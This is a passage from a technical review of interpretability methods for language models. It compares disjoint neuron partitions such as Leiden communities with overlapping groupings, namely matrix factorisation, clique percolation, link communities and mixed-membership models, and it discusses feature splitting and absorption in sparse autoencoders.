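Shilov and colleagues checked the scores in step 1 against 28 neurons that earlier researchers had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 61 to 93 per cent of the known ones, depending on the task.

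They then tested the groups by ablation on up to ten million new prompts. For each prompt they measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities for the next token do not change and grows as they move apart. A group passes on a prompt if three conditions hold within some set of layers:

- Ablating the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
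- Ablating every other MLP neuron in those layers, except the always-on ones, changes it little (at most 0.2).
- Ablating the group and the other neurons together, again except the always-on ones, changes it substantially (at least 0.7).

The last condition excludes cases in which the layers hardly matter. Without it, almost any group could count as sufficient there.

Thousands of groups passed on some prompts. One consists of eight neurons that help with addition, and another of nine that determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there". A group of two neurons lowers the probability of the word "fraction". Among 5,281 groups from a single resolution that each passed on at least ten prompts, a language model classified 42.3 per cent as completing common phrases.

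### The group for words after "an"

After "an", one group of six neurons across six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". To check the reverse, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an" and ablated the six neurons, which gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead ablated all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six and four always-on neurons, the median divergence was 0.053.

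They also tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group passes. They turned off all other MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones. The table gives the average divergence for some subsets.

| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All but any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the neuron that does most on its own (in layer 14) | 0.68 |
| That neuron and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
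| All but those two | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and most can partly replace one another. In the group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, however, removing just one of the seven neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

These results indicate which errors in a hard partition the tests would detect. If Leiden had put one of the weaker "an" neurons in a different group, the remaining five would still have been sufficient, and the tests would have missed the error. Without the strongest neuron, the other five might have failed the necessity test, because that neuron alone held the divergence to 0.68, just below the threshold. Without its most important neuron, the copying group would have failed outright, and its prompts would have counted as unexplained.

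The tests are weaker at detecting groups that mix functions. A group can preserve a prediction just as easily with a few unnecessary neurons, and ablating neurons that are inactive on a prompt has no effect. A group made of two unrelated mechanisms could therefore pass on prompts that use either mechanism. Shilov and colleagues report that most groups they inspected had consistent effects, and their automatic classification put 5.3 per cent of groups in a residual category that includes those without a consistent effect. But they warn that the classification's labels may be inaccurate.

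### Coverage at one resolution and at several

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if some group passes all three tests in at least one layer. The explanation is partial because the group need not account for what happens in the other layers. They tried fourteen values of γ and, for each number of values, found the combination with the highest coverage.

| Number of resolutions | Values of γ | Held-out prompts explained |
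|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 5.74% |
| 2 | 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 3 | 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 4 | 128, 256, 512, 1024 | 9.66% |
| 5 | 64, 128, 256, 512, 1024 | 10.13% |
| 6 | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1024 | 10.28% |
| 14 | 0.25 to 2048 | 10.37% |

The best single partition explains slightly more than half of what all fourteen explain together. The best pair of resolutions does not include the best single resolution, so one that works well alone may add little to others. Nearly all the gain comes from the first six resolutions, and a search on the training prompts alone picked the same six. With these six, coverage falls to 8.7 per cent if a single group must explain at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent if it must explain at least twelve.

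Some groups might pass just because they contain influential neurons. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues ran a separate experiment on one million prompts, shuffling neurons between groups within each layer while preserving the size of every group and how often each neuron appeared. The first 10,000 real groups explained 9.94 per cent of prompts, against 2.91 per cent for the shuffled ones. The grouping therefore matters a lot, but the shuffled groups still achieved more than a quarter of the real groups' coverage. One likely reason is that a single strong neuron can sometimes account for most of a layer's effect, as in the "an" group.

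Close to 90 per cent of the prompts remain unexplained, and disjointness cannot account for all of them. Many predictions may depend on far more than 128 neurons, and the method analyses only the last token position, so it misses mechanisms that gather information at earlier positions. Shilov and colleagues do name disjointness as a limitation, however, because it can "force a shared neuron into only one of the groups that use it". It can also separate neurons that work together.

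### How pooling lets overlap back in

Each run of Leiden produces a hard partition, but the groups pooled across runs can overlap. A neuron can be in one group at γ = 128 and in a different group at γ = 512, and both groups go into the pool.

The six-neuron example shows how far this helps. Leiden's objective here adds up the weight of the edges inside each group and subtracts γ for every pair of neurons in it:

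Σ (weight inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group)

With the numbers of shared prompts as weights, the best partitions are:

- γ below 50: all six neurons in one group
- γ between 50 and 100: {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, or the mirror image
- γ between 100 and 200: {3, 4}, with every other neuron alone
- γ above 200: every neuron alone

Neurons 3 and 4 now appear in several groups, so the pool contains overlapping groups. But if the tie breaks the same way at every resolution, any two groups in the pool are either nested or disjoint, so the groups form a tree, and {3, 4, 5, 6} is missing. Both true groups appear only if the tie breaks differently at different resolutions.

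The problem is worse when one mechanism fires more often than the other. If the first four neurons fired together on 110 prompts instead of 100, the clustering would choose {1, 2, 3, 4} over {3, 4, 5, 6} at every resolution where a group of four appears. The weaker mechanism would never enter the pool in full, however many values of γ the researcher tried. Pooling can recover two overlapping mechanisms only if the clustering chooses each of them at some resolution.

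For the same reason, the rise in coverage from 5.74 to 10.28 per cent does not measure how much neurons are shared. Some of the additional groups may share neurons that a single partition had to separate, while others may only be a better size for their mechanism.

Shilov and colleagues also allow for sharing by keeping the always-on neurons active whenever they test whether a group is sufficient, so in effect these neurons belong to every group. A hard partition of all the neurons would have had to assign each always-on neuron to just one group.

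### Neurons with one job and several mechanisms

The argument against hard partitions depends on some neurons being shared between groups. The traditional evidence for this is that many neurons respond to unrelated kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives two examples from layer 16 of a small Gemma model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. The method divided the first into 24 subunits and the second into 19, and these subunits are easier to describe. But these are selected examples, and a neuron that responds to several kinds of text may still do the same thing in all of them.

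Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, which seems to undermine the premise. He estimates that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its job to neighbouring cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, few neurons combine things arbitrarily.

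Even rare sharing can matter if the groups are large. Suppose that 7 per cent of neurons belong to two mechanisms, and that a partition assigns each of them to one of the two at random. A mechanism of six neurons would then keep all its members about 81 per cent of the time (0.965⁶), but a mechanism of 128 neurons only about 1 per cent of the time. The 7 per cent is only an illustration, because having two jobs is different from belonging to two mechanisms.

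Shone and Dunlap's neuron that adds "John" has one function, judged by its output. But the model reaches "John" from two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Gospels, presumably with the help of different neurons in each case. If groups correspond to the recall of particular facts, this neuron belongs in at least two of them.

Neurons are easy to reuse in this way. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the model's running state, and the context determines the multiple (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Any mechanism that needs that vector can use the neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, so a neuron can take on a role in a new behaviour without changing the vector it adds.

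Tigges and colleagues examined the circuits that neurons take part in, looking at what activates each neuron and what uses its output. They found that most neurons in the model they studied had either a single mode of operation or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had a few modes, which differed in how the neuron interacted with other components. This evidence bears more directly on the argument than a list of texts that activate a neuron. The finding suggests that a hard partition would suit many neurons fairly well and a minority badly. But even a single mode may serve several mechanisms if researchers define mechanisms more narrowly than modes.

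The number of neurons a model uses at once also does not determine whether each neuron can be placed in only one group. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token. Five tokens with no neurons in common would need 107.5 per cent, so at least two of any five tokens must share some. A hard partition still works if those tokens share whole groups, and fails only if they share part of a group and use the rest separately.

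The same applies to the 28 addition neurons that Shilov and colleagues used to check their method. Llama uses neurons from this set for sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The neurons are shared if each kind of question counts as a separate mechanism, but they can all stay in one group if addition is a single mechanism that several tasks use. Whether neurons are shared therefore depends partly on what counts as one mechanism, which can't be determined from data on individual neurons.

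### Training networks to fit disjoint groups

Another response is to train networks that divide cleanly, since ordinary ones do not. In 2021, Filan and colleagues made multi-layer perceptrons more clusterable with a special initialisation and a training penalty, and lost little accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, made the separation almost complete and tested whether it helped people to understand the network.

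They measure how well groups fit a weight matrix W by the share of its squared weights that stay inside a group:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same group) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

When C is 1, nothing crosses between groups. With k equal groups chosen at random, C is about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, spectral clustering into two groups gave a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues call such groups highly enmeshed.

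To separate them, they subtract a multiple of C from the usual training loss:

L = L_CE − λC

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the model's ordinary prediction error, and λ sets the weight given to separation. The table shows the effect on Pythia-70m, a small language model, after two passes through the finetuning data.

| Number of groups | Random | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
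| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Before this training, three of the five partitions were slightly worse than chance. Afterwards, about 95 per cent or more of the squared weight was inside the groups for every k. The researchers therefore choose the number of groups rather than discovering it in the network.

The same is true of which neurons go together. Golechha and colleagues tried clustering the network first, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they used arbitrary blocks of equal size. Arbitrary blocks do little harm in a network trained from scratch, because its neurons have no roles yet and can develop them within their blocks. A pretrained model is already organised, so finetuning may have to break up existing mechanisms to fit the blocks.

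High separation did not always reduce performance. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully separated. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reports a C of 0.99 for small image classifiers that performed about as well as the originals. But when a Gemma model was finetuned on chemistry questions in the 2025 study, the modular version performed worse. In theory, separation also limits how many nearly independent directions a layer can represent. That number grows exponentially with width, so several narrow groups can represent far fewer than one wide layer.

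The benefits for interpretation were smaller than the separation suggested. The 2024 paper concluded that groups in the image classifiers specialised in particular labels. It also pruned the networks to find the smallest circuit for each CIFAR-10 label, and found that circuits in ordinary networks had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in modular ones. Golechha and colleagues later argued that the penalty could not have caused this difference just by removing connections, because the connections it targets are only 0.37 per cent of the network. But the circuits are at most about 1 per cent of the network, so removing those connections could account for a considerable part of the difference.

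In language models, the evidence for specialisation is weaker still. The groups in the Gemma model did not specialise in different kinds of chemistry question. The 2025 paper contradicts itself on GPT-2 Small. Its main text reports that only one or two of the four groups in the modular model can predict most examples alone, but an appendix interprets the same measurement to mean that three often can. The paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and suggests as one possible reason that the measure of modularity works at the wrong granularity.

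## Groupings that allow overlap

Researchers can let groups overlap instead of training a network to fit disjoint ones. Many methods do this and produce a table with a row for each neuron, a column for each group, and a number in each cell. These numbers can have three different meanings, each of which implies something different about the network.

### Three meanings of 0.5 and 0.5

Suppose a neuron has memberships of 0.5 in a French group and 0.5 in a legal group.

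Membership is uncertain when a neuron belongs to exactly one group but the data do not determine which one. Mixture models express this uncertainty as probabilities. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) fits a mixture model to small trained networks, assuming that each community of neurons has its own typical pattern of connections to the neighbouring layers. The model uses a neuron's actual connections to compute the probability that it belongs to each community, then assigns it to the most probable one, which produces a hard partition. For this reason, *Model Selection Strategies for Determining the Optimal Number of Overlapping Clusters* (Rossbroich, Durieux and Wilderjans, 2022) classes such models with partitioning methods, even though their probabilities can look like overlap.

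Under graded membership, the neuron is divided between the groups, with shares that add up to 1. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani (2008), in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership*, compare this to a person of mixed ancestry. A DNA test can remove uncertainty about the person's ancestry, but the ancestry is still mixed. In one version of graded membership, the partial-membership model, the neuron's behaviour is always a blend of the two groups' behaviour. In the other, the mixed-membership model, the neuron acts as a member of one group at a time, and its shares are the probabilities of acting as a member of each group.

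Under full membership, the neuron belongs completely to both groups, so its row should be (1, 1). It becomes (0.5, 0.5) only if the row is rescaled to sum to 1. In the additive model that Rossbroich and colleagues study, every membership is 0 or 1, and an element's expected behaviour is the sum of the profiles of its groups.

These meanings imply different activations. Suppose a typical French neuron has an activation of 2 on French prompts and 0 on legal ones, and a typical legal neuron has the reverse. Ignoring noise, the neuron with the row (0.5, 0.5) should then have the following activations under each meaning.

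| Meaning | On French prompts | On legal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, truly French | 2 | 0 |
| Uncertain, truly legal | 0 | 2 |
| Graded, blended | 1 | 1 |
| Graded, one role at a time | 2 on about half, otherwise 0 | 2 on about half, otherwise 0 |
| Full | 2 | 2 |

More data should push an uncertain row towards (1, 0) or (0, 1), but should not change a graded or full one. A summary of the table can hide this difference. *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* (2016) estimates how many groups an element draws on with the formula exp(−Σ uⱼ log uⱼ), where uⱼ is the element's share in group j. The formula gives 2 for (0.5, 0.5) and about 1.4 for (0.9, 0.1). But it would also give 2 for a neuron that belongs to only one group and is equally likely to be in either, so it measures sharing only if the model assumes that elements are shared.

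### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, used it to divide the work of a network's hidden neurons into tasks:

1. Replace one input with its average over the training data, and measure the root-mean-square change in each hidden neuron's activation. Repeat for every input.
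2. Replace one hidden neuron's activation with its average, and measure the root-mean-square change in each output. Repeat for every neuron.
3. Rescale both sets of effects to run from 0 to 1, and join them into one row per neuron. These rows form the matrix V.
4. Choose the number of tasks, k. Fill a matrix T (neurons by tasks) and a matrix U (tasks by inputs and outputs) with random starting values.
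5. Update every entry of T and then every entry of U, and repeat:

t ← t × (VUᵀ)/(TUUᵀ)

u ← u × (TᵀV)/(TᵀTU)

Step 5 divides entry by entry, with the true table V in each numerator and the current reconstruction TU in each denominator. If the reconstruction is too small where an entry affects it, the ratio is above 1 and the entry grows. Because the updates multiply non-negative numbers, no entry turns negative, so tasks can add to each other but never cancel.

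Each row of U describes a task by the inputs it depends on and the outputs it affects. Each row of T gives one neuron's contribution to every task. These contributions don't have to add up to 1, so a neuron can contribute strongly to several tasks.

Watanabe and colleagues first tested the method on data generated by three independent networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. They trained a new network on the data, and the factorisation separated this network into three tasks that matched the three sources. It also grouped neurons from different layers, which their earlier methods could not do. But the true groups were disjoint, so the test does not show that the method can recover overlapping groups.

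Their other examples contain overlap, but there is no known answer to compare it with. They decomposed a network that predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot into three tasks, all of which contributed to the radish prediction. In a network that recognised simple diagrams, one task helped with rectangles, hearts and diamonds, and another with rectangles, hearts, triangles and lines. Because the effects in V have no sign, the tasks show that an input matters but not whether it raises or lowers an output. Watanabe and colleagues also had no statistical method for choosing the number of tasks.

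### Factorising the activations of language models

Neuron activations can be negative, so researchers cannot apply classical non-negative matrix factorisation without first transforming the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that most work on activations has therefore moved to semi-non-negative factorisation, which requires only one of the two matrices to be non-negative.

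Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied this to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They recorded activations as a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, defined by positive or negative weights on neurons. Each column of Y gives the strength of every feature on one token as non-negative numbers. To make the features sparse, the method sets all but the largest p per cent of the weights in each column of Z to zero.

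With 100 features per layer, more than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to new sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. Amplifying a feature also pushed the model's text towards the concept. On this steering test, the features beat those of SAEs and often matched or beat directions that the researchers computed from labelled examples. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50. The experiments used at most 400 features, so they do not show whether the method works with the many thousands that SAEs use.

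The features for the seven days of the week give unusually direct evidence of shared neurons. All seven share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons that the other six lack. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. Two exceptions involved neighbouring days: Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit, and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's.

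A hard partition would have to put the core with one day or make it a separate group, as in the six-neuron example. The interventions show that these neurons have the effects their overlap suggests. But the researchers chose the weekdays, an obvious case for sharing, as an illustration, so the result is not evidence of how common such cores are.

### k-means as a dictionary with one active feature

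Sparse dictionaries and k-means look like different kinds of method, but k-means is a limiting case of a sparse dictionary. Take the reconstruction x̂ = Df, leaving out the constant, and require f to contain a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The reconstruction is then one column of the dictionary, dⱼ, and the squared error is

‖x − Df‖² = ‖x − dⱼ‖².

For a given dictionary, the best feature for each input is the one whose column is nearest. Once the inputs are assigned to features, the best column for each feature is the average of its inputs, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances. Alternating these two steps is the k-means algorithm, with one cluster per feature.

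If the single active feature could have any positive strength, rather than being fixed at 1, the method would group activation vectors by direction and ignore their length.

If more than one feature can be active on an input, the groups of inputs can overlap instead of forming a partition. Suppose a French story has the activation vector (3, 0), an English contract (0, 3) and a French contract (3, 3). Two features, (3, 0) and (0, 3), reconstruct all three vectors exactly if both can be active at once, and the French contract then belongs to both groups. K-means with two clusters has to put two of the texts together, so it can't reconstruct all three vectors exactly. With three clusters it can, but its output doesn't link the French contract to the other two texts.

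Combinations also let a dictionary distinguish many more kinds of input. A dictionary of 100 features has 100 possible patterns if one feature is active per input, and 161,700 if exactly three are. SAEs allow even more patterns, because the number of active features can vary and each can have any strength above zero. K-means assigns each input to a single cluster, so it is a natural baseline for judging what an SAE gains from this flexibility.

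### Overlap among inputs and overlap among neurons

Overlap can occur among inputs, as when the French contract activates several groups, or among neurons, as in the weekday core, where one neuron helps to form several features. A method can allow one kind of overlap without the other. In the factorisation A ≈ ZY, overlap among inputs appears as several non-zero entries in a column of Y, and overlap among neurons appears as several non-zero entries in a row of Z.

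| | Each input activates one group | An input can activate several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron is in one group | Separate modules, used one at a time | Leiden communities at one resolution |
| A neuron can be in several groups | k-means on activation vectors | SAEs and semi-non-negative factorisation |

k-means on activation vectors puts each input in one cluster, but a cluster's centre usually involves many neurons, which other centres use too. The neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B are the opposite case. At any one resolution they share no neurons, yet nothing prevents a prompt from using several of them.

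The two kinds of overlap therefore need separate evidence. Several SAE features can be active on a sentence even if no neuron has several roles. For example, in a dictionary where every neuron is its own feature, many features can be active at once, but no two share a neuron. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model. Behaviours like this one can be described sparsely without features that share neurons, though the sets of neurons that work together may still overlap.

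### Overlapping communities in graphs

Other methods look for overlapping groups in a graph. One is clique percolation, which Palla and colleagues introduced in 2005 in *Uncovering the overlapping community structure of complex networks in nature and society*. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. The method finds all cliques of a chosen size s, treats two as adjacent if they share s − 1 nodes, and merges every chain of adjacent cliques into a community. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) describes this as a clique that "rolls" through the graph by swapping one node at a time. A node can be in several communities if it belongs to cliques that are not joined by a chain.

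In the six-neuron example, neurons 1 to 4 fire together and so do neurons 3 to 6. Clique percolation can recover both groups in full, but only with s = 4. At that setting there are two cliques, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, which stay separate because they share only two neurons. With s = 3, the triangles {1, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} share two neurons and are adjacent, so all six neurons merge into one community. With s = 5, there are no communities.

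Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann (2009), in *Link communities reveal multi-scale complexity in networks*, keep a hard partition but apply it to links instead of nodes. Two people may be both relatives and colleagues, but most pairs have one main reason for their connection. A node then belongs to every group that contains one of its links. For two links that meet at a node, the method compares the nodes at their other ends, i and j:

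S = |n₊(i) ∩ n₊(j)| / |n₊(i) ∪ n₊(j)|

Here n₊(i) is the set containing i and its neighbours. The method merges the most similar links first, which builds a tree. It then cuts the tree where the groups have the highest average link density. Density is scaled so that a group with just enough links to stay connected gets 0 and a clique gets 1.

The six-neuron example shows how much the result depends on the cut. If only links with a similarity of 1 merge, the two main groups of links touch exactly the right neurons, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, but three links remain unmerged and the density score is only 0.24. At the next level all the links merge and the score rises to 0.60, so the standard rule selects a single community of six neurons. Ahn and colleagues also allow a direct search for the best score, which recovers both true groups with a score of 0.85. The link between neurons 3 and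 4 still has to go into only one group, although it belongs in both.

Ahn and colleagues compared link communities with three other methods, including clique percolation, on 11 biological, social and other networks. Link communities agreed best with outside information about the nodes, such as the known functions of proteins. In a metabolic network, common molecules such as water and ATP belonged to very many communities. Earlier researchers had removed these molecules before looking for groups, much as Shilov and colleagues set aside the always-on neurons.

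Airoldi, Blei and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels*, use graded membership instead. Their model supposes that a graph arises as follows:

1. Each node receives a list of shares in the k groups, adding up to 1.
2. For each pair of nodes, each of the two picks one group at random according to its shares.
3. A table gives the probability of a link between those two groups, and chance decides whether the link exists.

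A node can therefore act as a member of one group towards one neighbour and of a different group towards another. Fitting the model means inferring each node's shares from the links. Airoldi and colleagues applied it to friendships and rivalries among 18 novices in a monastery. A statistical criterion selected three groups, which matched the main factions that an anthropologist had described. The model also gave mixed shares to two of the three novices he had identified as waverers. The third showed mixed membership only when the researchers analysed each relation separately instead of combining them, and then only in some relations, such as influence, but not esteem. A graph that combines several kinds of connection between neurons could similarly hide that some neurons belong to more than one group.

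Overlapping groupings have been studied less in artificial neural networks. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, measured overlap in small image classifiers but detected communities with a hard-partition method. They also linked each class of image to the neurons most active on it. In most cases, training increased the number of neurons linked to only one class and reduced the number linked to exactly two.

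They then scored these class groups by modularity, which measures how much more strongly the members of a group are connected than chance predicts. A version of modularity that allows overlap usually correlated more strongly with training accuracy than the ordinary version did. In the second layer of the MNIST network, for example, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.23. This is weak evidence that the overlapping version describes the network better, because that version counts neurons in several groups less. Its score therefore tends to rise as training reduces overlap, and accuracy rises over the same period.

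### What overlap costs

A hard partition into k groups allows k possible assignments for each neuron. If a neuron can belong to any combination of groups, there are 2ᵏ possible assignments. With 100 groups, that is about 10³⁰ compared with 100. Overlapping groups will use some of this extra flexibility to fit noise, so a better fit alone does not show that neurons belong to more than one group.

*Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) corrects for this by counting the bits needed to describe both the groups and the graph. For a network of books on American politics, the description took about 1,938 bits with three disjoint groups, 1,931 with three overlapping groups, and 1,946 with two overlapping groups. The paper concludes that these differences are too small to firmly reject any of the three. For most of the real networks it covers, especially large ones, disjoint groups gave the shorter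 description.

This result uses a different standard from Ahn and colleagues, who argue that overlap is pervasive, so the two need not conflict. A protein may have two functions even if recording both takes more bits than it saves. Neither result shows whether groups of neurons overlap, because both come from social, biological and technological networks.

A partition can also represent four overlapping groups by giving each of the 15 possible combinations of them its own group. In an example in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, the partition is the shorter description when enough nodes belong to several groups. Four overlapping groups and 15 disjoint groups can therefore describe the same network, so a count of its parts means little unless the reader knows whether they can overlap.

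The data may not determine the amount of overlap. Suppose two neurons have the effects (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two outputs. One factorisation has the tasks (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both neurons contribute to both tasks. Another has the tasks (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each neuron contributes to only one. Both factorisations reproduce the data exactly without negative numbers, so choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as a preference for sparse tasks or for sparse neurons. The algorithm also finds only a local optimum, so different random starts can lead to different answers.

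Methods that allow overlap also need a setting for how much the groups overlap. In the model of Heller and colleagues, this is a parameter, *a*. If the French group has 75 per cent of all membership and the legal group 25 per cent, then as *a* approaches zero, three quarters of the neurons become purely French and the rest purely legal. As *a* grows very large, every neuron becomes 75 per cent French and 25 per cent legal, although the overall shares are unchanged. Heller and colleagues can estimate *a* from the data, whereas other methods leave the researcher to choose a setting, such as the percentage of weights kept in each feature or the size of the cliques. The number of groups must be set as well, and Rossbroich and colleagues found almost no guidance on choosing it when groups overlap.

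### When disjoint groups are preferable

The drawbacks of overlapping groups are acceptable if the aim is to describe which neurons each mechanism uses. They are harder to justify if the aim is a simple map of the network, or a set of parts that researchers can study one at a time. A partition needs only one label per neuron. It also makes ablations easier to interpret, because switching off one group doesn't switch off any neurons in the others.

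When groups overlap, ablating one also removes part of the others. If a researcher switched off every neuron in the Monday feature, this would include the core it shares with the other days, and the model might get worse at all seven. Switching off only the neurons exclusive to Monday would avoid this, but would not test the whole feature.

A partition can give the core neurons, which all seven days share, their own group. Shafran and colleagues found that Monday to Friday share additional neurons, as do Saturday and Sunday. The neurons for the days of the week could therefore form ten disjoint groups: the common core, one group for Monday to Friday, one for the weekend, and one for each day. Researchers could ablate each group separately and list the groups that make up each day. Whether this is simpler than seven overlapping features depends on how many combinations of groups the network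 uses, and for the days of the week there are few.

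## Dictionary size and the search for basic features

Broad features in a small SAE often split into narrower ones in a larger SAE, even though SAE features can overlap and the larger dictionary could keep every feature of the smaller one and add more. Leask and colleagues describe an example of this splitting that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for passages that encode ordinary text.

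Dictionary size affects granularity much as the number of clusters does, but for a different reason. K-means clusters have to shrink on average as their number grows. SAE features don't have to become narrower as the dictionary grows, but the training objective favors it. For example, if a broad base64 feature is split into one for letters and one for digits, the two are never active on the same token. The split therefore doesn't raise the penalty on active features, and each new feature can fit its own tokens better.

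Splitting is thus weak evidence that the network uses the narrower concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two. Dictionaries that are too small distort in the other direction, because merging correlated concepts into one feature can reduce their error. Researchers call this hedging.

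Some feature splits do little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Someone who wants all the tokens starting with either can use both features.

### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it found every such token with no false positives. But it did not activate on the token "short", where a feature for that word activated instead.

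The "short" feature recorded the first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

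Their explanation is that absorption makes the description sparser without making it less accurate. Let *a* and *b* be perpendicular unit vectors in the directions of a general concept (the parent) and a specific one (the child). The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is either *a* or *a* + *b*. Consider a parent feature that responds to *a* − δ*b* and writes *a*, and a child feature that responds to *b* and writes *b* + δ*a*. Absorption is absent at δ = 0 and complete at δ = 1.

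| Activation | Parent feature | Child feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | a |
| a + b | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If the parent occurs alone with probability r and together with the child with probability q, the average total strength of the two features is

r + q(2 − δ).

Total strength falls from r + 2q without absorption to r + q with full absorption, so penalising it favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four concepts and an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one occurred only alongside another. At the frequencies they used (25 per cent for the parent, 5 per cent for the child), absorption lowers the pair's total strength from 0.30 to 0.25.

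*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also lets the length of the direction *b* + δ*a* exceed one, while many SAEs cap it at one. This cap reduces the saving from absorption but does not remove it. At full absorption, the child feature would need a strength of √2 instead of 1, for a total of about r + 1.41q, which is still less than r + 2q.

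The proof also assumes that both concepts always have the same strength. When the simulation let the parent's strength vary, the parent feature did not switch off completely. It fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were present at their normal strength, which let the SAE correct for the variation. Absorption also weakened but did not disappear when the child occurred with the parent only 95 per cent of the time.

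Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per input. The evidence comes only from identifying first letters, where the right answer is known. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

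### Whether any dictionary size gives basic units

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity.

To test whether an SAE's set of features was complete, they moved features between SAEs of different sizes. The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Adding a feature from a larger SAE usually reduced the smaller SAE's error if none of the smaller SAE's features had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Adding a closer match usually increased the error, because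 the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice.

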